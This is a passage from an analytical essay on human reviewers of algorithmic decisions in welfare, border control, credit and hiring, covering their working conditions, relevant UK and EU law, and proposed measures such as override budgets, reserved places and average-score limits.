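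Reviewers can also lack information about the person. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis focusing on Rotterdam, describes how Dutch municipalities took over more welfare services in 2015 and were told to provide them more cheaply and efficiently than the state had. Consultants, companies and officials promoted dashboards and predictive software. They also expected data to make decisions fairer by replacing the individual judgement of frontline staff and so removing their biases.

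At the same time, the first contact between a claimant and an official changed from a meeting to an online form. Much of their later contact is spent collecting information and filling gaps or correcting mistakes in the municipality's data. Kersing notes that personal meetings have not disappeared, but officials no longer rely fully on their own discretion.

Using a form protects a claimant from an official who dislikes her accent, but the form has no field for the fact that her sister can look after her child from next month. Whether the protection is worth the lost information depends on the decision. If someone qualifies for a payment because of their age and address, most of what an official would learn by meeting them should not affect the decision. But when an official has to judge whether a course would help someone get a job, the relevant facts are often ones that nobody thought to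 put on the form.

### Records that staff have to repair

Some reviewers spend part of their time making the software usable before it can support any decision. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) report on a two-year ethnography at an American child welfare agency. Caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into algorithms used for critical decisions. When the tools did not work properly, staff did what Saxena and Guha call repair work, restoring the administrative processes that the tools had disrupted. They received no extra time or resources to do this.

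Saxena and Guha describe the result as harm to the fairness of the process, which can occur even if the final decision is right. They found that staff made inconsistent and unreliable decisions. Suppose, for example, that a caseworker must rate a father's drinking before the software lets her book a home visit, but she has not met him yet. She chooses the middle of the scale. A colleague in the same position phones three relatives first, and another chooses the lowest rating because he has no evidence of a problem. The family's score therefore depends on who handles the file.

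This kind of failure adds random differences between decisions about similar families, without making decisions harsher or more lenient overall. The agency bought the software to make decisions more consistent, so these differences work against its aim. The caseworker also loses the hour she might have used to find out that the father stopped drinking last year.

Agencies still have strong reasons to buy such tools. They have heavy workloads and high staff turnover, and some grants favour agencies that invest in new data systems. The press criticises agencies both for taking children from their parents and for failing to remove a child who is later killed, so managers want decisions that look consistent and defensible. By 2021, 26 American states had considered predictive software for child welfare and 11 were using it, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey that Saxena and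 Guha cite.

One simple tool in their study was more successful and led to better outcomes. It supported caseworkers' own decisions within a trauma-informed approach, which takes account of how frightening or violent experiences affect a family. But the agency first had to invest heavily in the conditions for using the tool properly, so it is hard to separate the tool's effect from the investment's. Some of the benefit might have appeared even with a paper checklist.

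British border officers could not get wrong records corrected. In October 2024, the Home Office replaced its border information platform with Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes as they came up. Helios draws on records that belong to several organisations, and only a record's owner can change it, but the Home Office had created no proper way to report mistakes to the owner. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, so the owner could hardly tell whose record was wrong. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, wrong records led to people being held for additional checks.

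In the first ten days of Helios, from 2 to 11 October 2024, staff sent 87 requests for corrections, about nine a day, to the old team, which could no longer make them. In October 2025, the ministry introduced a temporary online form, and by March 2026 officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, at least 40 a day. Some of the difference may come from a backlog of old mistakes. But the Home Office admitted that staff may have failed to report errors because they did not know how, so a small number of complaints in 2024 was poor evidence that the records were accurate.

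Letting only the owner change a record stops a hurried or corrupt officer from deleting a genuine warning, and it prevents several versions of the record from circulating. These advantages are worth having only if the owner hears about mistakes and corrects them quickly. Otherwise an officer may realise that a traveller is harmless and let her through, but a colleague will stop her again on her next trip.

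A similar problem could affect recommendations. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office systems listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official who accepts an IPIC recommendation based on such a record may be using sound judgement on false information, and no rule about giving reasons would reveal the error.

### Unclear goals

Reviewers who have time and accurate records still need to know what the algorithm is for. Suppose an employment office has one place left on a course and two candidates. Their chances of being in work six months later are:

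| Candidate | Without the course | With the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduate | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Long-term unemployed man | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

If the office wants as many course participants as possible to end up in work, it should choose the graduate. If it wants as many people as possible in work overall, it should choose the man, because the course makes more difference to him. Suppose the algorithm is designed for the second goal and recommends the man, but nobody has told the counsellor about that goal. She assumes the first goal, concludes that the software has made an obvious mistake, and gives the place to the graduate. If counsellors do this 50 times, they lose 50 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 7.5 jobs.

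Each of these overrides would look sensible in the file. The counsellor might even get praise for them if her manager receives a monthly report on participants but none on the town's unemployment rate. When the goal is unclear, reviewers follow whatever goal they already had, or the one their manager measures, so they don't all lean in the same direction.

Reviewers cannot necessarily learn the goal from the law either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies and behind-the-scenes decisions in the development of the Polish profiling algorithm. If the developers have interpreted a law in their own way, a counsellor who carefully follows the statute may unknowingly work against the algorithm. Reviewers notice that they lack guidance. The volunteers in the European Commission's experiment asked for more guidance on when to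 override, and Privacy International's complaint describes the Home Office's guidance to caseworkers as inconsistent.

An organisation might argue, with some justification, that a reviewer can do her job without knowing its goals. When the two offices separately tried to close the gap between men's and women's approvals, they reversed it. A manager could sensibly manage the overall balance herself and ask reviewers only to correct the facts, such as by checking whether a man's work history is complete.

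That division of labour works if the reviewer's task is limited to facts and she knows it, but not if, under the handbook, she must also depart from "inappropriate" recommendations. She cannot judge whether a recommendation between the two candidates for the course is inappropriate without knowing which goal the course is meant to serve.

### Blame without authority

A reviewer who does not know when to depart from a recommendation may still have to answer for the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

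Elish draws her examples from accidents. Official accounts of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stressed the operators' errors, but a light in the control room had led the operators to believe that an open valve was closed. Before an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its autopilot switched off in bad weather, leaving control to pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude. The operators in both cases did make mistakes, but Elish argues that other people had designed the situations that made those mistakes likely.

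The comparison between aviation and office work is imperfect. An air crash leads to an inquiry that can uncover faults in the system, whereas somebody who wrongly loses a benefit may never find out that software played a part. Blame can also extend beyond frontline staff. The Dutch scandal led the government to resign, though only after parents had fought the tax authority for years.

Adensamer and colleagues write that employees who decide with the help of software usually keep the final responsibility, yet in most cases have no say in whether or how the organisation uses it. Drawing on earlier research, they define responsibility as an obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and accountability as liability for ensuring that somebody does. A manager can delegate responsibility, but in most circumstances cannot delegate accountability that comes from the law or the organisation.

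Suppose a manager asks a reviewer to check every recommendation but allows three minutes for a check that takes ten. Under these definitions, the reviewer is responsible for the check, but the manager is still accountable for making it possible and cannot remove that accountability by adding a line to the job description. The paper also makes responsibility conditional on having the skills and knowledge to understand and question the system's decisions. A Dutch official who did not know why an application had been flagged would not have met this condition.

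Under such arrangements, a reviewer without authority may accept every recommendation, because if a decision turns out to be wrong, she can point out that the software was wrong too. Adensamer and colleagues cite evidence that people accept automated decisions without question when they have little say. A reviewer who would be blamed more for missing a danger than for intervening needlessly may instead intervene too often, whatever the software recommends. Their paper is mainly a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often either happens.

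It also cites an argument that workplace algorithms often leave an organisation's inefficiencies in place and shift the burden to workers. The repair work in child welfare fits this description. If the agency's software produces bad records, caseworkers fix them between visits, so the agency doesn't necessarily pay for better software.

Organisations can defend naming one person as the decision-maker. A claimant then has somebody to ask for an explanation, and a reviewer who has to sign a decision will probably read the file more carefully than one who doesn't. But signing can make her more careful only if she has the information and time to discover a mistake, and can change the decision without harming herself.

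The case file makes it easy to overlook the reviewer's working conditions. It contains her name, the recommendation and the decision, so an inquiry that starts from the file will identify her first. The choice to allow three minutes per check is probably recorded in a budget from two years earlier, under somebody else's name.

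## What the law asks of reviewers and organisations

Reviewers face both demands under the law as well as at work. Data protection law and administrative law protect a person's claim to have someone consider their case. Discrimination law also covers how a rule or practice affects whole groups. A reviewer cannot see those effects in one file, so responsibility for them falls mainly on the organisation.

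### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if legislation authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

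In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the software suggests. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

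The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. Without this interpretation, OQ could not have got a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

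The SCHUFA judgment sets no percentage at which a lender relies too strongly on a score. Suppose a loan officer reads every file, thinks independently and still refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, because the scores are accurate. Her bank's results look the same as those of a bank whose staff click "refuse" without reading the files. A court might well distinguish between the two, but the judgment does not explain how, because it did not examine what the lender's staff had done with the score. The Austrian court that sided with the AMS in 2025 relied on counsellors' authority to override the algorithm. An organisation with an agreement target would find that argument harder to make, since the target is evidence that it wants decisions to follow the software.

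In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far under Article 22, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority found a complete absence of human intervention. The deactivations took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since changed its practices and appealed, according to the law firm Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. Because the authority found no human intervention, the case gives little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do.

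### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes scoring people by their predicted behaviour.

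Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

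A British employer can therefore reject applicants without human review, but a person will then consider an applicant's case only if the applicant asks. Few American patients appealed when insurers refused them nursing home care, and many job applicants may not ask either.

An employer that wants to keep its decisions outside these rules must make sure that its reviewers really decide. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. She should do this for every person and not just in spot checks, because decisions that nobody checks remain automated.

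The ICO found that recruiters often fall short of this. Most of the employers it contacted believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers selected the candidates. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, the software labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

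This habit can also create a disparity between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the software labels 20 from group A and 40 from group B red. If the manager gives proper individual consideration only to the others, 80% of group A but only 60% of group B get it. If one in ten red candidates has a good reason that the score didn't reflect, two people from group A and four from group B lose the chance to explain it to anyone.

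The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had promised final guidance for the summer, and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, would follow but is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The final guidance does not seem to have appeared by early October.

### Policies without exceptions

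English administrative law has a much older rule about individual consideration. When Parliament gives a public authority discretion, the authority may adopt a policy for using it, but may not "fetter its discretion" by refusing to consider exceptions to the policy.

The leading case, British Oxygen v Minister of Technology, reached the House of Lords in 1970. The ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. It lost, because the ministry was entitled to have such a policy as long as officials would listen to anyone with something new to say, and they did not have to make an exception after listening.

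An override budget could break this rule. Suppose an authority lets its reviewers change up to 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and they have made all 50 changes by March. The next applicant explains that the algorithm has missed something important about her. If the reviewer must reject her without considering the explanation, the authority has probably fettered its discretion. (The 1970 case was about a written policy, so applying it to a limit on overrides is an inference.) An agreement target is harder to challenge on this ground because it doesn't forbid any overrides, although a reviewer afraid of missing it may give an applicant's explanation just as little consideration.

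This rule does not apply to private companies. A bank can generally refuse to make exceptions to its lending policy, as long as it complies with data protection, consumer and discrimination law. Legislators or regulators can impose a similar duty on private companies, as American regulators did when they required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances.

### Discrimination across many cases

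Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an organisation discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It discriminates indirectly if a provision, criterion or practice that it applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives contain similar definitions.

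A pattern in outcomes can by itself be evidence of a disadvantage. The Home Office used to require some civil servants to pass a skills test before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. In Essop v Home Office (2017), the Supreme Court held that the candidates did not have to explain the difference in order to claim indirect discrimination. The Home Office could still defend the test by showing that it was justified. An examiner could not have noticed the disparity from a single paper, even if she marked every paper correctly.

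Public bodies in Britain also have an equality duty. When they carry out their functions, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty concerns how they make decisions and does not require equal outcomes.

An organisation cannot fulfil this duty just by having a reviewer. South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to look for wanted people, and officers checked each match before anyone acted on it. The campaigner Edward Bridges took the force to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. It accepted that the officers' checks were an important safeguard, but held that they did not fulfil the duty, partly because people make mistakes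 too.

The law also limits how an organisation can achieve equal rates. If an employment office sets a lower cut-off for Black applicants, it treats white applicants less favourably because of race. This is lawful only if it falls within the Equality Act's provisions on positive action, which allow, for example, proportionate measures to overcome a disadvantage.

To monitor its decisions by ethnicity, an organisation also needs data on people's ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. A 2026 amendment to EU law widened the legal basis for some data processing meant to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

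### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in recruitment, education and credit assessment. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it are able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
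- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article doesn't mention time, but it is hard to argue that a reviewer who is too rushed to check a recommendation has the necessary support.

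A reviewer could have all five abilities in Article 14 without knowing how many men and women her office approves. The Act deals with group effects through other duties. Providers must examine their training data for bias, and deployers must monitor the system in use and report risks to people's rights. But these duties mainly concern the software. A gap between groups that appears only after reviewers override recommendations is easier to miss, because the provider never sees the final decisions and the deployer may check only the recommendations.

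None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties for systems used in employment, education and credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. Most of the reviewers discussed here would come under the 2027 date if they worked in the EU.

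### Assumptions about the reviewer

Legal duties of oversight rest on the assumption that the reviewer knows when to intervene, has the ability and authority to do so, and has the right intentions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers such assumptions too optimistic. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example of each one failing, but does not offer a legal interpretation.

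Judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts serious violence by a partner, and were unsure how much weight to give its scores. Training under Article 26 could fix this, but it is harder to ensure that reviewers are able to check the tool's work. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. This criticism applies more to checking a prediction based on thousands of records than to interviewing the person concerned. A counsellor cannot recalculate a job seeker's chances in her head, but she can find out by asking that the form is wrong about childcare.

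Some local managers in Poland limited their staff's authority by discouraging or prohibiting changes to job seekers' profiles, because they feared scrutiny from above. When reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the system is making the decisions and set up its oversight accordingly.

The assumption about intentions is the most relevant to the conflict between the single case and the goal. The EDPS borrows the term "fitting intentions" from earlier research and defines it as a commitment to address risks while considering the people affected, individually and collectively. Its example of failure is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and demanded money from welfare recipients based on mismatched income data. Staff had the formal power to stop a wrong demand, but their targets rewarded the number of demands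 they issued, and many went out without a proper check.

Better targets might have changed how those staff treated individual claimants. But a reviewer who wants to treat groups fairly can do little if she doesn't know her office's admission rates. If the law also requires her to protect groups, somebody has to give her those figures or make the judgement for her.

### One override and two applicants

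Suppose that a British public authority runs the course with 100 places. Group A is white, group B is Black, and the separate cut-offs are lawful positive action. This time the reviewer makes only one override, admitting the woman who had nursed her father, and the software makes room by withdrawing a Black man's recommendation. The admission rates change from 50% for each group to 51% for group A and 49% for group B.

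The reviewer is responsible for how she treated the woman. She was right to listen, because an authority with discretion must be willing to consider exceptions. Her reason must also be honest, and one she would have accepted from a Black applicant. If she would not have accepted it, she has discriminated directly, and both she and the authority can be liable under the Equality Act. The authority has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination.

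She would probably not be liable for the gap of two percentage points. Indirect discrimination requires a provision, criterion or practice, and in Ishola v Transport for London (2020) the Court of Appeal held that a one-off decision is not necessarily a practice. She also did not choose who would lose a place.

The authority made that choice when it decided to withdraw places from the applicants with the lowest raw scores. Whenever a reviewer admits somebody, another applicant loses a place under this rule, usually a Black applicant because group B has the lower cut-off. The authority would have to show that the rule is proportionate, which would be difficult if it had set separate cut-offs because it believed that raw scores put group B at an unfair disadvantage. The equality duty also requires the authority to consider how the rule affects Black applicants, and the reviewer's careful interview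 does not satisfy that duty.

If the authority were in an EU country, the system would probably count as high-risk, because the AI Act covers admission to vocational training. From December 2027, the provider would be responsible for designing the software so that the reviewer could override it, and the authority would be responsible for giving her the training, powers and support she needed.

The man also has a complaint under data protection law. Nobody considered his case before the software removed him from the list, and on the ICO's reading, the reviewer's involvement in the woman's case does not count for his. His rejection was therefore probably solely automated. The ICO also treats decisions about access to a public service as significant. Since the cut-offs depend on ethnicity, which is sensitive data, the authority could lawfully automate the decision only if he had explicitly consented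 or if the law provided for it on grounds of substantial public interest. Even then, he could ask for a person to look at his case. If that person finds that he too has an excellent reason for a place, 101 people have a good claim to 100 places, and none of these laws determines which of them should be refused.

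## Measures that reduce the conflict and what they leave

A reviewer may depart from an organisation's goal because she does not know what it is, because she has personal reasons to avoid it, such as fear of blame, or because she has no personal stake but thinks something else matters more in this case. Missing information, conflicting incentives and competing values need different measures. A clearer handbook, for example, does not help a reviewer who knows the goal but fears blame.

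Any of these reasons could explain why the counsellor gave the last place on a course to the recent graduate instead of the long-term unemployed man. If she would change her mind on learning that the office wants as many people as possible in work, she lacked information. If she would change it only once her manager stopped counting how many participants find jobs, the problem is her incentives. If neither would change her mind, because she thinks the graduate has earned the place by studying hard, she disagrees with the office about values. It makes sense to start by telling her the office's goal, because an apparent disagreement about values may disappear once she knows it.

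### Written goals and examples of good overrides

Before managers can explain a goal, they have to agree on what it is. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest interviewing them about their aims and how much each one matters, drafting an objective, and revising it until it roughly matches what they want. Managers who can't put a number on how much an aim matters can usually choose between two outcomes. If they prefer 600 people in work with a 4-point gap between men and women to 620 people with a 10-point gap, they are willing to give up 20 jobs to narrow the gap by 6 points, so each point is worth at least 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, jobs to them.

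A number of this kind is little help to a counsellor deciding a single case. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore also propose showing reviewers example cases in which the organisation would expect them to depart from the recommendation. An employment office could describe a mother whose sister has started looking after her child, and explain that the form overstates her care duties. For contrast, it could describe a man who was unusually charming at his interview, and explain that charm doesn't predict whether he will benefit from the course.

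Another suggestion is to work out a reviewer's values from her past decisions and compare them with the organisation's. Suppose the office would accept a 5-point smaller gain in the chance of a job to help someone who has been unemployed for years. A reviewer who regularly accepts a 15-point smaller gain gives the long-term unemployed three times the intended advantage, perhaps without realising it. Her manager can then discuss this specific difference with her instead of telling her to follow the algorithm more often.

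There is little evidence for any of these proposals. Green reviews experiments in which explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Those explanations covered the prediction, not the organisation's goal, so the results don't refute the proposal. But they are a reason to test the examples on reviewers before relying on them.

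The main objection is that reviewers may treat the examples as a complete list. An applicant whose circumstances resemble none of them would then be worse off than if the office had published nothing. Including the reasoning in each example should help, since reviewers can apply it to cases that look quite different. Some managers may also prefer to keep the goal vague, since a minister who announces that the government will sacrifice 3.3 jobs for each point of equality is likely to be criticised.

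### Running totals across offices

Even a reviewer who knows the goal cannot tell from one file whether the organisation is meeting it. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest giving reviewers statistics on everyone's decisions while they work, together with advice on how to use them.

In the example of the two offices that reversed a gap between men and women, live totals would have prevented the reversal, because the offices would have seen when they had moved the necessary nine places from men to women. But someone would still have had to decide how many of the nine each office should move. If office 1 had moved five and office 2 had moved four, men and women would have had the same overall approval rate of 35%, but office 2 would have approved none of its 20 men.

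A more serious objection is that showing reviewers totals by group can lead them to decide by group. If the screen shows that the office has approved 44% of men and 26% of women, the quickest way to narrow the gap is to favour the next woman. She then benefits from a figure that has nothing to do with her circumstances, and a man who applied a week earlier might have received her place. In Britain, favouring her would also be direct discrimination unless it counted as lawful positive action.

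The office could show approval rates only to the managers who set cut-offs and divide places, and give reviewers totals for their own work. Suppose the algorithm has rejected 50 people in each of two groups, A and B, and eight in each group have a good reason for an exception. A reviewer who interviews 40 of the rejected people in group A and 10 in group B will find, on average, 6.4 people with such a reason in group A and 1.6 in group B. If a report on her interviews prompts her to see 25 people from each group instead, she will find an average of four in each. She does the same number of interviews and finds as many exceptions on average, without lowering the standard for anybody.

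This won't help if the groups differ for some other reason, such as the model being wrong more often about one of them. It also takes more work than counting decisions, because the office has to record whom the reviewer spoke to.

Staff may disagree about which totals to collect. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) describe three workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit organisation whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Software recommends loans, and the lender, who is not an employee, makes the final choice. The workshops produced possible indicators of three kinds of justice:

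| Kind of justice | What it concerns | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Whether the platform treats and presents people respectfully | Borrower and photo characteristics; depth of information for lenders |
| Procedural | Whether decisions are consistent and transparent, and leave people some control | Share of lenders who search for themselves; loan features such as the time remaining |
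| Distributive | Whether the outcomes are fair | Risk to the lender against benefit to the borrower; people's views on fairness |

The employees could name individual indicators but struggled to combine them. They had no way to predict how improving one indicator would affect the others, and one employee suggested experimenting with different weights. Another pointed out that recommending the loans lenders like best gets more loans funded, which is good for borrowers in general but favours some loans over others.

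Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues intend the indicators to start discussions between departments, not to settle them. That seems sensible for an employment office too, since a figure used to raise questions does less harm than one used as a target. There is no evidence yet that the indicators make decisions fairer. The dashboard that would display them is still future work, and neither borrowers nor lenders took part in the workshops.

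### Equal effort for agreement and disagreement

A reviewer who has to explain overrides but not agreement will accept some recommendations that she thinks are wrong. Requiring equally long explanations for both would bring her threshold for overriding back to 50%, but it would take much more time. If reviewers handle 1,000 cases, override 50 recommendations and need 15 minutes for each explanation, explaining only the overrides takes 12.5 hours, while explaining every decision takes 250 hours, which few offices could spare.

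Requiring reasons for every override and a random tenth of agreements would save time but barely help. Agreeing then takes 1.5 minutes on average, and a reviewer who would spend 25 minutes to avoid a mistake overrides only when she is more than 77% sure that the recommendation is wrong, compared with 80% if only overrides need reasons. A better method is to select 50 cases at random before anyone decides them and require reasons in those cases whatever the decision. This takes 12.5 hours and restores the 50% threshold. However, most overrides would then have no written reason, which makes prejudice harder to detect and may not satisfy the law. Requiring one sentence in every case, at a minute each, would take about 17 hours and may be the best compromise.

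Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions. But the caseworkers in Douglas County discussed each report before they looked at the score, and then mostly looked for faults in scores that differed from their own view. Committing to a view early protects it from the software's influence but may make the reviewer more determined to defend it.

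The organisation has to read what reviewers write, and its choice of whom to check affects what they do. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend reviewing the reasons of staff who often depart from recommendations. If managers check only those people, everyone will learn to override less, as staff in Allegheny County did when they heard about the monthly meetings. Checking a random sample of all decisions, including those of reviewers who never override, avoids this. Green also proposes that agencies check whether overrides differ by race.

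### A limit on average scores

An override budget works even if reviewers ignore their managers' advice, but it can still let them change a small group's approval rate substantially. It also counts an override for a strong applicant just below the cut-off the same as one for a very weak applicant. Green notes that several official guidance documents treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the software too often, so a strict budget could bring an organisation under the data protection rules that it hired reviewers to avoid.

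Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, analyses a more flexible limit. A firm has a test score for each applicant, and a manager interviews the applicants. The manager learns useful things that the test doesn't measure but also has personal preferences, and the firm can't tell which of these explains a choice. Frankel shows that under some conditions the best contract lets the manager hire any set of applicants whose average test score is high enough.

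Suppose a firm has three jobs and six applicants, and requires an average score of at least 60. The last column shows each applicant's real value to the firm, which only the manager knows.

| Applicant | Test score | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 50 |
| E | 40 | 70 |
| F, the manager's nephew | 20 | 20 |

The test alone would select A, B and C, with an average score of 70 and a total value of 210. The manager discovers that E is much better than his score and hires him instead of C. The average falls to 63.3, which the rule allows, and the total value rises to 220. If she hires her nephew instead of C, the average falls to 56.7, which the rule forbids. An override budget of one change would have allowed either hire.

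The rule limits exceptions by counting how many points each one takes off the average. If the nephew were D, she could hire him, but then she could not also hire E, because A, D and E average only 56.7. She would have to decide whether hiring her nephew matters more to her than hiring E, her best discovery. The firm never has to ask for her reasons, which she could make up anyway.

This is a theoretical result about hiring. In the study of 15 firms, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. This suggests that some managers have too much freedom, but the study did not test a limit on average scores. The limit also treats a strongly biased manager and a very well-informed one the same, since both will want to hire many low-scoring applicants. If F were a brilliant applicant who had been ill on the day of the test, the rule would still exclude him.

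The level of the limit matters a great deal, because at 70 the manager could make no exceptions. The naviHealth target also limited a total, and its 1% margin left case managers almost as little room. If one group's scores are too low because of its circumstances, the firm should also use adjusted scores. Otherwise every applicant from that group uses up more of the manager's allowance.

### Places reserved for exceptions

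In the example of the 100-place course, a reviewer's eight exceptions displaced eight people from group B. The office could instead let the algorithm fill 92 places, 46 from each group, and reserve eight for people reviewers recommend. If all eight came from group A, the final split would be 54 to 46, a gap of 8 points rather than 16. The office would also never have to withdraw a recommendation to make room for someone else.

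Eight applicants whom the algorithm would have recommended still go without a place. But the office now decides in advance how to spread this loss between the groups, which is an improvement on letting it depend on who happened to have the lowest scores.

The office should reserve places only for exceptions who would gain more from the course than the applicants they displace. Suppose the course raises the displaced applicants' chance of a job by 20 percentage points, and raises it for the eight exceptions by 40, 36, 32, 28, 24, 18, 14 and 10 points. Reserving five places adds 0.6 expected jobs, while reserving eight adds only 0.42. Reviewers given eight reserved places will probably find eight exceptions, so they should be able to return unused places to the ordinary list without explaining why.

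Reserved places will run out, but a public authority must still listen to the next person with a good reason. Releasing a few places each month would reduce this problem, though people who apply at the end of a busy month would still miss out.

### Cases for people and cases for software

An organisation can also avoid some conflicts by not assigning the same decision to both a person and an algorithm. Green proposes dividing the work according to how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, with stricter standards when the stakes are higher.

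| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Dividing the work between software and people works well for whole types of decision. Software can check whether someone is old enough for a payment, and a person can decide whether a course would help them. Sorting individual cases within one type is harder, because the record may not show which ones need a person. On file, the woman who had nursed her father looked like anyone else with a two-year gap in employment. An office that sends only unusual files to reviewers will miss people whose unusual circumstances are not recorded, so it also needs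 to interview some people at random to estimate how many it misses.

The quality of the scores can help an organisation decide where interviews are most useful. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes* (2025) models an organisation that can select applicants itself or delegate the choice. The groups in the model are equally good, but one group's scores are either too low or less precise. If the scores are 10 points too low for everyone in the group, the organisation can add 10 points without interviewing anyone, but it cannot correct imprecise scores this way.

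Suppose ability follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The scores are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 in group A and 15 in group B. The best estimate of the ability of someone with score $s$ is

$$50 + (s-50)\,\frac{10^2}{10^2+\sigma^2}$$

The less precise the score, the closer the estimate of ability stays to the average. An organisation that wants people with an estimated ability of at least 60 would require a score of 62.5 from group A and 82.5 from group B. About 13% of group A and 4% of group B would pass, although 16% of each group has an ability above 60. An interview reveals more about people in group B, so a reviewer with little time can do more good by interviewing them. But members of group B would then face more questions than everybody else because of a fault in the software.

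### Shortlists that differ from the reviewer's own

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* that an algorithm should sometimes rank cases differently from how its user would. In their model, an algorithm picks a shortlist and a person chooses from it, but the person sometimes confuses options of similar value.

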